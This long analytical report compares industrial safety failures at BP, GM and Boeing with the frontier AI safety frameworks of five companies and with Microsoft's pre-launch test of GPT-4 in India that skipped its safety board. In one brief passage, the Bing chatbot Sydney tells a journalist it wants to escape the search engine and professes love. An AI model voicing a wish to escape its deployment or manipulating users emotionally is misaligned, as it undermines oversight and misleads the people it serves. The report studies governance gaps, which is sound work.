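BP had tried stop authority before. In 2006 it appointed a chairman for its American business, Bob Malone, who told Baker and colleagues that he had an "ultimate veto" on safety matters in the United States, though no direct authority over operations. He retired in 2009. If his successor kept the veto, it did not help in the Gulf, where the decisive choices were small, technical and made within hours. Putting specialists inside the divisions was a more sensible way to oversee such choices.

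It is hard to tell whether this worked. After 2010, BP sold many of its assets and regulators watched it closely, so any improvement has several possible causes. Fatal accidents also continued. A naphtha fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers in 2022, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) drew on its findings from that fire when it looked back at Texas City twenty years later.

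### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) specified how much force it should take to turn an ignition key, but one engineer approved a switch for the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars that took far less. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key while the car was moving, which stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM did not recall the cars until 2014, about a decade after its engineers first learned of the stalling. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* reports 2.6 million affected cars and, by GM's count, at least 13 deaths. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

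GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told a Senate subcommittee that his firm had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. He found that engineers had known about the stalling since the cars went into production but treated it as a matter of customer convenience rather than safety, so several committees debated whether each possible fix was worth the money.

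That was apparently an honest mistake, though it looks like relabeling. The engineers studying the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key also switched off the airbags, because people elsewhere in GM had designed the cars to work that way. GM even had a committee of engineers from different vehicle systems who, according to Valukas (2014) in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, were supposed to notice when a problem in one system affected another. In March 2005 the committee received a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. GM had warned its dealers about the stalling the month before, but not its customers.

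In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one but kept the old part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why later Cobalts had a different accident record, since on paper all of them had the same part. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes a police report that connected the switch to an airbag failure. GM had an electronic copy in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

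An outside expert working for a dead driver's family identified the problem with GM's ignition switches by taking two apart and comparing them, as the chairman explained in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the record of a June 2014 hearing. GM had not done this in more than seven years of investigation. Even after learning the result, the company took another ten months to order the recall.

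Valukas found no deliberate cover-up and cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his remark that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but he wrote that he could not work out who had made the decisions. Barra said the report contained no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Fifteen people left the company, and GM put a single executive in charge of vehicle safety.

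The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report left out documents showing that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect, and called it a corporate defense against criminal charges. At the House hearing, Representative Diana DeGette pointed out that the report named no senior leader as responsible. GM's board had commissioned and paid for the report, so its finding that top executives did not know deserves some caution. Its account of the engineers' confusion is easier to trust, because that account embarrassed the company and matches what the lawsuit uncovered.

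If Valukas was right, better incentives alone would not have fixed the problem. An engineer who cared only about safety would still have needed to learn what the airbag designers knew. GM's failure occurred between departments working on the same cars, so knowledge can get lost even in a company with few divisions.

### Boeing's rules and what employees understood

Boeing makes airliners, military aircraft and satellites in separate divisions. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration has let selected Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, so the arrangement depends on a rule against managers pressuring them. In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

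The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new flight-control software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) traced many decisions to Boeing's commercial goal of letting airlines move their pilots to the new plane without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. In 2013, staff on the program worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Unlike the engineers at GM, they had a stated commercial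 reason for the relabeling.

Top managers set the commercial goal, but it is less clear how much they knew about its consequences. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he judged catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing never told the FAA. In 2017 engineers discovered that a light meant to warn that sensors disagreed did not work on most of the new planes. They decided it was not a safety issue and could wait for a software update. Boeing has said its senior leaders first heard of this after the Lion Air crash.

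Boeing then centralized more of its safety oversight. In 2019 it created a board committee on aerospace safety and a company-wide safety organization, and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of business units. It also adopted a safety management system, a formal program for reporting hazards and acting on them.

In February 2024, the FAA's expert panel published the findings of an independent review that Congress had ordered. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found that the new procedures followed the accepted international framework, but many employees could not explain what the safety management system was for. The panel also saw a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture. Procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused people, especially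 across different sites. Staff also doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. The restructuring had reduced managers' power over the employees who act for the FAA, but managers could still affect those employees' pay and furlough ranking.

In January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without four bolts. Nobody had made the record Boeing required for such a removal, so no inspector knew to check the work. The factory had bypassed a basic rule nearly five years after the second crash, but this does not prove that confusion about the safety system caused the accident, and the expert panel was not investigating it.

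Boeing responded to the panel's report by saying that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up and had more work to do. Its experience after 2019 suggests that a reorganization may not solve the problem quickly. The company had a motive to change and the right structure on paper, but employees still did not understand what they were supposed to do.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

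Investigators pick cases because something went badly wrong. To see whether headquarters affects behavior in ordinary firms, researchers have looked for events that changed its influence or incentives for reasons unrelated to safety.

*When the Boss Comes to Town* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) found that misconduct at facilities declined after new airline routes shortened the trip from headquarters, which made it easier for managers to visit. The study compared these facilities with others whose travel time did not fall. The airlines' decisions to open the routes had nothing to do with the facilities' conduct.

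They did not observe the visits, so closer supervision is only one explanation. Xavier Giroud had used the same method in *Proximity and Investment* (2013) and found that easier travel raised investment in a plant by 8% to 9%. A plant with newer equipment may break fewer rules even if nobody from headquarters checks on it. Attention from headquarters seems to help either way, and BP's Texas City refinery had too little supervision and too little investment.

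In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied how protecting parent companies from liability affects their subsidiaries' pollution. American appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. The Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which gave parents in some parts of the country protection that parents elsewhere already had. Toxic emissions from subsidiaries of the newly protected parents rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The increase did not seem to come from changes in production. The subsidiaries had invested less in equipment that reduces pollution.

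This fits the earlier calculation of who pays for an accident, except that here headquarters, not the division, bore too little of the loss. Conditions at the plants still got worse, which suggests that parent companies had already been influencing their subsidiaries' environmental spending.

Pressure from investors also matters. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, matched injury records from individual American workplaces with stock analysts' profit forecasts for their parent companies. Firms that exactly met or barely beat the forecast are the most likely to have strained to reach it. About one in 24 of their workers was injured or fell ill in a year, a rate about an eighth higher than the one in 27 at firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

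That result is a correlation, and firms that barely hit their targets may differ in other ways. But the link was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries raised a firm's insurance premiums more, as one would expect if managers were weighing safety against profit.

These effects are much smaller than the inquiries might suggest. A shift of 5% to 12% is worth preventing, but it means most plants behaved much as before when the pressure on them changed. Texas City, where headquarters, local managers and the bonus plan all created the same pressure for years, is probably an extreme case.

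### What carries over to AI

Some of these failures have close equivalents at AI companies. GM changed a part without changing its number. An AI company can similarly update a model and keep its name, and anyone comparing test results from before and after would assume they concerned the same system. BP's unreviewed last-minute changes resemble a product team connecting new tools to a model after the lab has tested it.

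Safety metrics could also mislead an AI company as the injury rate misled BP. Chatbot insults are easy to count, but a drop in their number would reveal little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The largest difference from AI is that physical accidents are counted. Employers must report workplace deaths to the government, air crashes make the news within minutes, and injury and emissions records made the statistical studies possible. Harm from AI is often harder to notice or trace. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it to their later illness, and no agency keeps a general register of such cases, so no one could repeat Caskey and Ozel's study for AI products today. AI companies also get less of the feedback that eventually forced BP and Boeing to reorganize.

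Refiners also know their hazards far better than AI developers do. By 2005 the industry had understood for decades why a flare was safer than an open vent, so investigators could say exactly which precaution BP had failed to take. AI developers are still arguing about which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them, so their central rules have to leave more to the divisions' judgment.

A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, whereas GM had to get millions of cars back to dealers to replace the switch. This makes a slow response from the AI company harder to excuse. But a company cannot recall a model it has released for anyone to download, and withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done.

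The inquiries also don't show how often central rules fail, because companies that have had no disaster aren't investigated as thoroughly. Successful programs such as SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, attract less attention. BP's refineries allow a small comparison. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses at all five, but the refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, had an open and trusting culture under the same London headquarters and the same 91 expectations. Local managers evidently made a large difference, and an investigator who had visited only Texas City would have blamed more of its condition on headquarters.

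## Whom do the written AI safety policies cover?

The frontier safety frameworks of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI apply to AI models, so whether a framework binds a particular division depends on which model the division uses and whether and how it has modified that model. BP's 91 expectations, by contrast, applied to every American refinery the company ran.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an older policy in April. xAI's current policy (2026) took effect on June 30. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from 2025, is the oldest of the five.

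All five policies deal with severe harms, such as help with making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Other policies cover cases such as a chatbot giving a teenager bad medical advice. In the table, fine-tuning means extra training that adapts a finished model, compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, and an open-weight release lets anyone download the model.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | xAI |
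|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Google, with no mention of Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | xAI LLC, with no mention of SpaceX |
| Which models trigger it | General-purpose models that come near or exceed Google's others | Models that frontier AI laws cover | "Frontier models developed by Amazon", undefined | Models likely to set a new high in a dangerous area or match one already found dangerous; any with 10²⁶ training operations | xAI's "frontier AI models", undefined |
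| Sister companies | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Updated or fine-tuned versions | New tests if Google thinks new abilities could undermine its earlier decision | Screening if fine-tuning takes over a third of the base model's compute | New tests before major updates that could raise capabilities | Minor changes keep the original's risk level and safeguards | Optional smaller tests |
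| Open-weight releases | Can go ahead below the recommended security level if benefits outweigh risks | No separate rule | No separate rule | Testers must try retraining the model for dangerous tasks | No separate rule |
| Internal use | Approval only for high-risk uses of models that could speed up AI research or escape control | No separate rule | Launch conditions cover public release only | Regular risk assessments | A general rule covers "use" |
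| Other firms' models | Outside the definition | Only after heavy fine-tuning by Microsoft | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Who approves a launch | An unnamed "governance function" | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | "Senior leadership" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named |
| Does the approver answer for revenue? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the Chief AI Officer runs the lab that builds the models | Not stated |
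| Main exception | Small releases to trusted testers can skip the full tests | Delegates can decide | None stated | Trials on a small share of users need only a preliminary assessment | Trusted partners and governments may get fuller access |
| Who checks compliance | Google itself, yearly, with review by "corporate governance bodies" | Internal audit and the board | A company-wide responsible AI program | An internal governance team and the board | Legal and compliance staff |

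### Where the company ends

The missing clause on sister companies matters most at xAI, because only xAI LLC, not its parent SpaceX, makes the promise. The framework would not cover a model trained by another SpaceX division. It mentions the social network X, which belongs to the same group, only as a place where xAI looks for public complaints about its models.

Google defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google". Read literally, this makes giving a new model to Waymo, a sister company, an external deployment that would normally require a full set of tests first, while giving it to YouTube's engineers would be internal use, with fewer checks. Google probably did not have its sister companies in mind when it wrote the definition.

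### When a tested model changes

Companies update their models constantly, and the frameworks differ a good deal in what they require when that happens.

Google runs its full tests before the first external release of a new model. It treats later versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. It repeats the full tests only if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It runs quicker checks after rounds of further training to find out whether the full tests are needed. This leaves a lot to Google's judgment, but without some filter the company would have to repeat every test for every minor patch.

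Microsoft uses a number. It screens a fine-tuned model when

compute for fine-tuning > ⅓ × compute for the base model

Microsoft's rule applies to other firms' models as well as its own. If Microsoft does not know how much compute another firm used, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If a model is known to have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶, about 30 times as high. The rule is therefore loosest for the largest models, which tend to be the most capable.

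A third of the original compute is also far more than customers would need to undermine a model's safety training through fine-tuning, which Amazon acknowledges in its framework they could do. Microsoft partly makes up for this with a second rule, under which it repeats its deeper tests on a model that has already had them if the model's risks change materially, for instance because customers gain the ability to fine-tune it. The gap is mostly in models that never had those tests, including those Microsoft gets from other developers and adapts lightly.

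Meta's policy has the best clause of the five on this point. It presumes that a model with minor changes has the same risk level as the original and requires safeguards at least as strong. An Instagram team that adapts the company's main model therefore can't drop the safeguards by calling the result a new model. The policy also calls for a new public report when a change materially increases dangerous capabilities. Meta's examples include connecting the model to tools that run code or to software that lets it act on its own.

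Under its policy, xAI must test a model before releasing it publicly, and it promises a full assessment at least once a year. Between full assessments, it "may" run smaller tests, for instance after an update or when it builds the model into another of its systems in a way that raises the risk.

### Who signs off

Meta first named its decision-makers in the 2026 version of its framework. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him, carries it out. Together they assign each model the risk rating that determines its safeguards. Either can approve a launch, although another passage calls for the Chief AI Officer's approval.

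According to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang also heads the lab that built Muse Spark, the model Meta launched in April 2026. The framework does not give him a revenue target, but he answers for the model's success and can approve its launch. A safety reviewer who works under him lacks stop authority because she cannot block a release he wants. Employees can report violations confidentially, but their reports go to Wang and the director as well as to Meta's internal governance team. Wang's approval is not the only check, since Meta requires a risk review for every new launch and its board oversees compliance.

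At Amazon, the team that runs the tests must report any dangerous result to the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The senior vice president has an interest in launching the model, while the other two have less, which is presumably why Amazon included them. Unnamed senior leaders then make the decision.

Microsoft gives the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance program, who are at least nominally separate from the people building the model. The executives also have to judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out everything the model can do. But they can delegate the decision, and the text doesn't limit whom they choose.

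Google and xAI do not make clear who would be responsible for launching a dangerous model. Google's section on governance is a single short paragraph, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. Google's "appropriate governance function" may be the Trust & Compliance Committee that David Bledin described to investors, or another group. If Meta launched a dangerous model, the public would know who was responsible.

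None of the five companies promises an outside audit of whether it followed its own framework. Microsoft comes closest, with an internal audit team that it describes as independent.

### How much the exceptions matter

Some exceptions are easy to defend. Google can give a model to a few trusted testers without running the full tests if its governance function accepts the risk, and testers often find problems that the lab missed. Google also requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the danger of an employee misusing a model.

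When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Microsoft similarly considers how much its model adds to the tools people can already get, including open-weight models. This makes sense for any one launch, because withholding a model does little good if criminals can download an equally capable one elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer lowers the standard for all the others.

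Meta's new framework softens the listed responses to risk but makes the thresholds easier to reach. The response to a "critical" risk was "Stop" and is now "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a "high" risk was "Do not release" and is now "Deploy with mitigations". The new wording looks weaker, but the old version required a stop only if Meta could not reduce the risk, and under the new one Meta still can't proceed until it has. To reach the thresholds, a model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it only has to contribute substantially to one. Meta (2026) called the new version more rigorous, which is a fair description of the thresholds.

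In Meta's example of an acceptable result on one biological weapons test, a model answers at least 80% of dangerous questions safely, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around its safeguards. Such a model could still give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions that came with a trick. Meta presents these figures as an illustration and may demand more of riskier models.

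xAI, by contrast, described quantitative thresholds in the policy it issued on December 31 (xAI, 2025) but dropped them from the June version. The June version does promise that xAI will continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable, whereas in December 2025 METR did not count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether xAI keeps this promise, because the policy no longer defines acceptable risk with a number.

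### From the lab to a subsidiary

Suppose Google DeepMind finishes a new Gemini model that turns out to be good enough at hacking to reach Google's threshold for cyberattacks.

The framework applies most clearly in the lab. Google has to test the model before its first external release. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and tests by outsiders. Google's own staff may use the new model during testing. For this internal use, Google has to consider whether the model's weights are secure, but it doesn't need the misuse safeguards that an external release would require.

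Next, Google puts the model into the Gemini chatbot. Because the model has reached a threshold, the governance function must first judge the remaining risk acceptable, based on a written argument called a safety case. The policy covers the steps up to this point well.

Six months later, the chatbot team connects the assistant to users' email and bank accounts without changing the model. Google's rule on new versions concerns improvements in the model, so it does not clearly apply. Google tries to test models with the kinds of tools that developers are likely to add, and it may revise its assessment if monitoring finds problems. But no clause requires the team to return for approval before adding the bank connection. RAISE, Google's separate launch process, handles that approval. Under Meta's framework, the same change could require a new report if it made the model materially more dangerous.

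Google Cloud then sells access to businesses. This is another external deployment, so the risk again has to be acceptable, and Google can take into account how many people will get access. If the model had reached no threshold, it would already have counted as safe enough for any deployment under the framework. The framework has no clause on what customers build, but Google (2026) describes separate content rules and a Prohibited Use Policy for that. Similarly, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a service card from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for one of Amazon's own models, advises customers to assess the system on their own material for each use and refers them to the company's usage policies.

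Finally, suppose Google buys a small biotechnology company. If the new subsidiary builds a product on Gemini, the tests of Gemini still provide some evidence about the product's safety. But if the subsidiary also has its own model for designing proteins, that model falls outside Google's definition of a frontier model because it is not general-purpose, even if it is better than Gemini at modeling dangerous proteins. Google may choose to test such models but does not have to. If Alphabet runs the company separately, as it does Isomorphic Labs, it is unclear whether the protein model even belongs to Google, and probably no clause in the framework applies to it.

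Meta's policy would have the same gap, because its definition also covers only general-purpose models. Microsoft's screening would depend on whether a frontier AI law covered the protein model.

### Other firms' models in the cloud

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to models that other companies built. Their frameworks mostly leave these models out, on the assumption that the developer has tested its own model. In a 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft asked readers to consider its answers alongside those of OpenAI, whose models it used in its products and sold through its cloud.

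A cloud provider's own framework would not apply to another developer's model that it hosts, which is reasonable when the developer has a framework. OpenAI has one, but METR's December 2025 list includes none from Alibaba or Tencent. The list may omit Chinese documents that METR doesn't count as frontier safety policies, and both companies may have internal rules. Still, a cloud provider that hosted an open-weight model from either company could not point to a listed framework that the developer had followed.

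The provider can still protect its own customers by adding a filter, which it can do without the developer's cooperation. When Microsoft began hosting Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, it turned on its own filter for harmful content by default. Such a filter does not reveal what the model is capable of, and someone can avoid it by downloading the model elsewhere. None of the three companies' frontier frameworks requires one.

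### Should companies test the model or the product?

The companies have good reason to concentrate on the model, because its training determines whether it can explain how to make a nerve agent. A team that builds a shopping assistant on top of it does not change that. Testers therefore try to find the most the model can do, often with its safeguards off and extra tools attached. If they succeed, no product built on the model can be more dangerous than the test showed, and testing fifty products separately would be a waste. Few product teams employ anyone who could run a test for biological weapons. Microsoft adds that screening its most advanced models exempts the many weaker ones from this process, though its broader rules still cover them.

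All of this depends on the lab having found the real upper limit of what the model can do, even though product teams may add new tools later. xAI concedes in its framework that it is difficult to anticipate every use of its models.

Even if the lab gets the limit right, many safeguards are built into individual products. Microsoft limited the number of exchanges per session in Bing Chat, a chatbot built partly on OpenAI's GPT-4, because long conversations tended to drift. Another product using GPT-4 would not have had that limit unless its own team added one. So testing the model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but someone still has to check that each product prevents users from accessing that ability.

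The frontier frameworks hardly cover users. Meta's framework includes a harm only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. If a chatbot slowly made a million lonely people more isolated, that harm would probably not qualify. Meta says its other safety processes handle gradual harms.

Nvidia, which makes AI chips as well as models, takes a different approach by basing its risk categories on a model's intended use and how independently it acts, as well as on its capabilities, according to METR. The assessment therefore considers the product from the start. However, METR finds no capability thresholds or conditions for halting a deployment in Nvidia's policy, and the company could lower a rating that depends on intended use by relabeling that use.

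For severe risks, it seems best to leave the difficult testing to the lab and require product teams to show that the safeguards still work in what they have built. Meta's rule on inherited safeguards partly does this with little extra work. The rule would be stronger if it required a check for every new tool or larger group of users, and if someone outside the lab decided whether a change was minor.

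Microsoft covers the product side in a separate document, its Responsible AI Standard. The company says its wider governance program applies to every AI model and system it develops and deploys, so in principle it covers an Office assistant that runs on OpenAI's model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a thorough redesign of the standard over the past year. The standard now has separate parts for models, platform services and applications, according to *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026). Microsoft's report also describes a process in which a central team verifies, before a release, that the people responsible have dealt with the risks. On paper, Microsoft has the broadest coverage of the five companies.

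## Have Microsoft's central reviews constrained its product groups?

Despite its broad policies, Microsoft is responsible for the industry's clearest documented bypass of a safety review. In late 2022, it tested a version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India before a joint safety board had approved the model.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft's October 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before a product team deployed it. Staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced the model's risks, and the board reviewed the documentation. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product on its own. When it described the board, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that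 had gone through it and did not mention the test in India.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Bing users did not know they were trying a new model.

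OpenAI's own directors learned of the breach in India by accident. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which Altman briefs them for many hours without mentioning it. As one director, McCauley, was leaving the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that it was "kind of completely ignored". The passage calls the model involved an early version of ChatGPT, whereas Madhyamam Online calls it GPT-4.

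Microsoft has changed its account of how it tested a chat feature in India. In February 2023 it told Semafor that the tests had begun in late 2020, using "earlier models". Its spokesman Frank Shaw later denied to the New York Times that the Indian test had used GPT-4, but the company then confirmed that it had, according to Madhyamam Online. People at OpenAI had a motive to blame their partner, so Microsoft's confirmation makes the whole story more credible.

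Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described OpenAI's turn from research toward commercial products. She also testified that, in her view, the model itself posed no great risk. Musk's lawyers had called her to help show that OpenAI had strayed from its mission, so this concession is easy to believe. If she was right, skipping the review probably did little harm. But the Bing group could not have been sure of that in advance, because the review was meant to assess the model's risk.

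### Complaints that nobody passed on

One of Microsoft's testers in India wrote on a company forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed", and another thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the customer service representative who replied asked whether this was "a Bing issue". Futurism's *Beta Busted* reported that such complaints had appeared by late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot launched in the West.

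Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said in February 2023 that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. This looks like what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy, since the warnings were on a public forum but did not reach the people who needed them.

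It isn't clear which model wrote those replies. Microsoft had been testing its chatbot, code-named Sydney, on older models for some time, so the complaints may have nothing to do with GPT-4. They are better evidence of how Microsoft handled feedback than of what the board would have found.

### What could the board have done?

The board could review a model when someone submitted it. Microsoft has not explained publicly what would happen if a product group didn't submit one, or if the two companies disagreed about the result. OpenAI built its models on Microsoft's servers, so it probably had no technical means of stopping Bing from using GPT-4. It also relied on Microsoft for money, including a $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI could object, or threaten to be less cooperative with its next model, but only Microsoft's headquarters could discipline a manager at Bing. It is not publicly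 known whether it did.

Reviewing launches jointly with a supplier therefore did not give the supplier the authority to stop a launch. OpenAI knew enough about the test to advise against it, so a lack of information does not explain the failure, although it might in Aghion and Tirole's model of overloaded bosses.

The Bing group may not have considered the test a release. Search engines constantly try out changes on small groups of users, and an engineer could easily see a new model as another experiment. In that case, the bypass came partly from classifying a release as an experiment. However, Microsoft described the rule as covering any "downstream deployment", which seems to include testing a model on members of the public.

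### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft released Bing Chat to a limited group in February 2023. Within days, it told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape the search engine and it loved him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft responded by limiting users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. In its October paper, Microsoft listed the limit on chat length among its steps for managing risk but did not say it had added the limit after the launch.

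There is no good evidence that this launch bypassed Microsoft's review process. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI attacked the model extensively, and that a team of experts then tested the chatbot in numerous rounds before the preview. Other testers used it as ordinary people would. Microsoft doesn't give the date of the board's review of GPT-4, but nobody has shown that it came too late for the February launch. If Microsoft followed its process, the case is an example of means-ends decoupling, because the company did the required tests but they didn't prevent behavior that a journalist found in one long conversation.

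OpenAI warned Microsoft that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft launched it anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Tribune summarized in June 2023. This was not quite an override, because OpenAI was a supplier and not part of Microsoft's safety staff. But it was the second time in a few months that Microsoft had gone ahead against OpenAI's advice.

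Microsoft argued that some problems only appear in public. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, who told Axios that February, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The Decoder found contradictions between the launch and Microsoft's principles, but allowed that AI might do more good if companies develop it together with society. This argument has some merit, and a limited preview is safer than a full launch. But public testing only makes a product safer if the company reads the complaints, and Microsoft's team had missed some in India.

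That July, Microsoft (2023) promised that experts independent of the product team would test every high-risk system by attacking it before deployment. In October it was still setting up the process to do this consistently for generative AI. The promise covered who tests a product, but it would not have stopped a group from giving users access to a model without telling the testers.

### Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1

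Central review had a better result in 2025, when Microsoft was deciding whether to offer Grok 4, a model from Musk's xAI, on its Azure cloud service. Early tests reportedly found serious problems. Microsoft kept the model off general sale and gave a few business customers a closely supervised private preview, according to TechStory. The Azure group therefore could not sell a prominent new model to most of its customers.

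Microsoft had moved much faster with R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. Microsoft was offering it on Azure by January 29. A nine-day review could still have been careful, since a company can test a model quickly with enough staff. R1 was also attracting enormous attention that month, which gave Microsoft a strong commercial reason to hurry.

Microsoft may have treated the models differently because R1 did well in the tests and Grok 4 did badly, or because Grok had become an embarrassment. TechStory notes that the restriction followed a controversy over Grok producing sexually explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift, and a company protecting its brand would be wary of such a model whatever its testers found. An outsider could not choose between these explanations unless Microsoft published both sets of test results and the standard it applied to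 them.

The Azure decision and the Indian test also differ in how much control central staff had. Grok 4 could not appear in Azure's catalog until Microsoft put it there, so a reviewer could block it by withholding approval. The Bing group already had GPT-4 and could start a test without anyone's help. Azure also sells models from many developers and could manage without one of them, while Bing Chat was Microsoft's best chance in years to take search users from Google. Central review seems to have held where it was easy to enforce and Microsoft had fairly little to lose by complying, and failed where it was hard to enforce and Microsoft had more to lose.

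Two or three cases can't establish this as a general rule. Microsoft may also just have improved, since it expanded its review program in the nearly three years between the Indian test and the Grok decision. A harder test of that program would be whether a safety reviewer can delay one of Microsoft's own flagship products.

### Ten reviews a day

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's central rules on AI and oversees its riskiest projects. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the office defines "restricted" uses, which have specific limits, and product teams must notify it of "sensitive" uses. A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or interfere with human rights.

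A Responsible AI Council sits above the office. It meets senior leaders every quarter and includes vice presidents from every part of the business. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council. It can settle disputes between divisions, but several of its members presumably also want their own products to launch on time.

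The number of reviews has grown quickly. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The table shows what Microsoft discloses about releases in the 2026 edition, published in September.

| | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI cases | Nearly 2,500 |
| Sensitive Uses cases | More than 450 |
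| Launches that required a review | Not given |
| Cases in which reviewers required changes | Not given |
| Launches that reviewers delayed | Not given |
| Launches that reviewers refused | Not given |

Microsoft reviews nearly 2,500 cases a year, or about ten every working day. To keep up, it has trained staff inside the product groups to prepare teams for review, and it now sorts cases automatically. An employee answers a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks to this step, which is sensible because a team that gives a flattering answer could get a lighter review.

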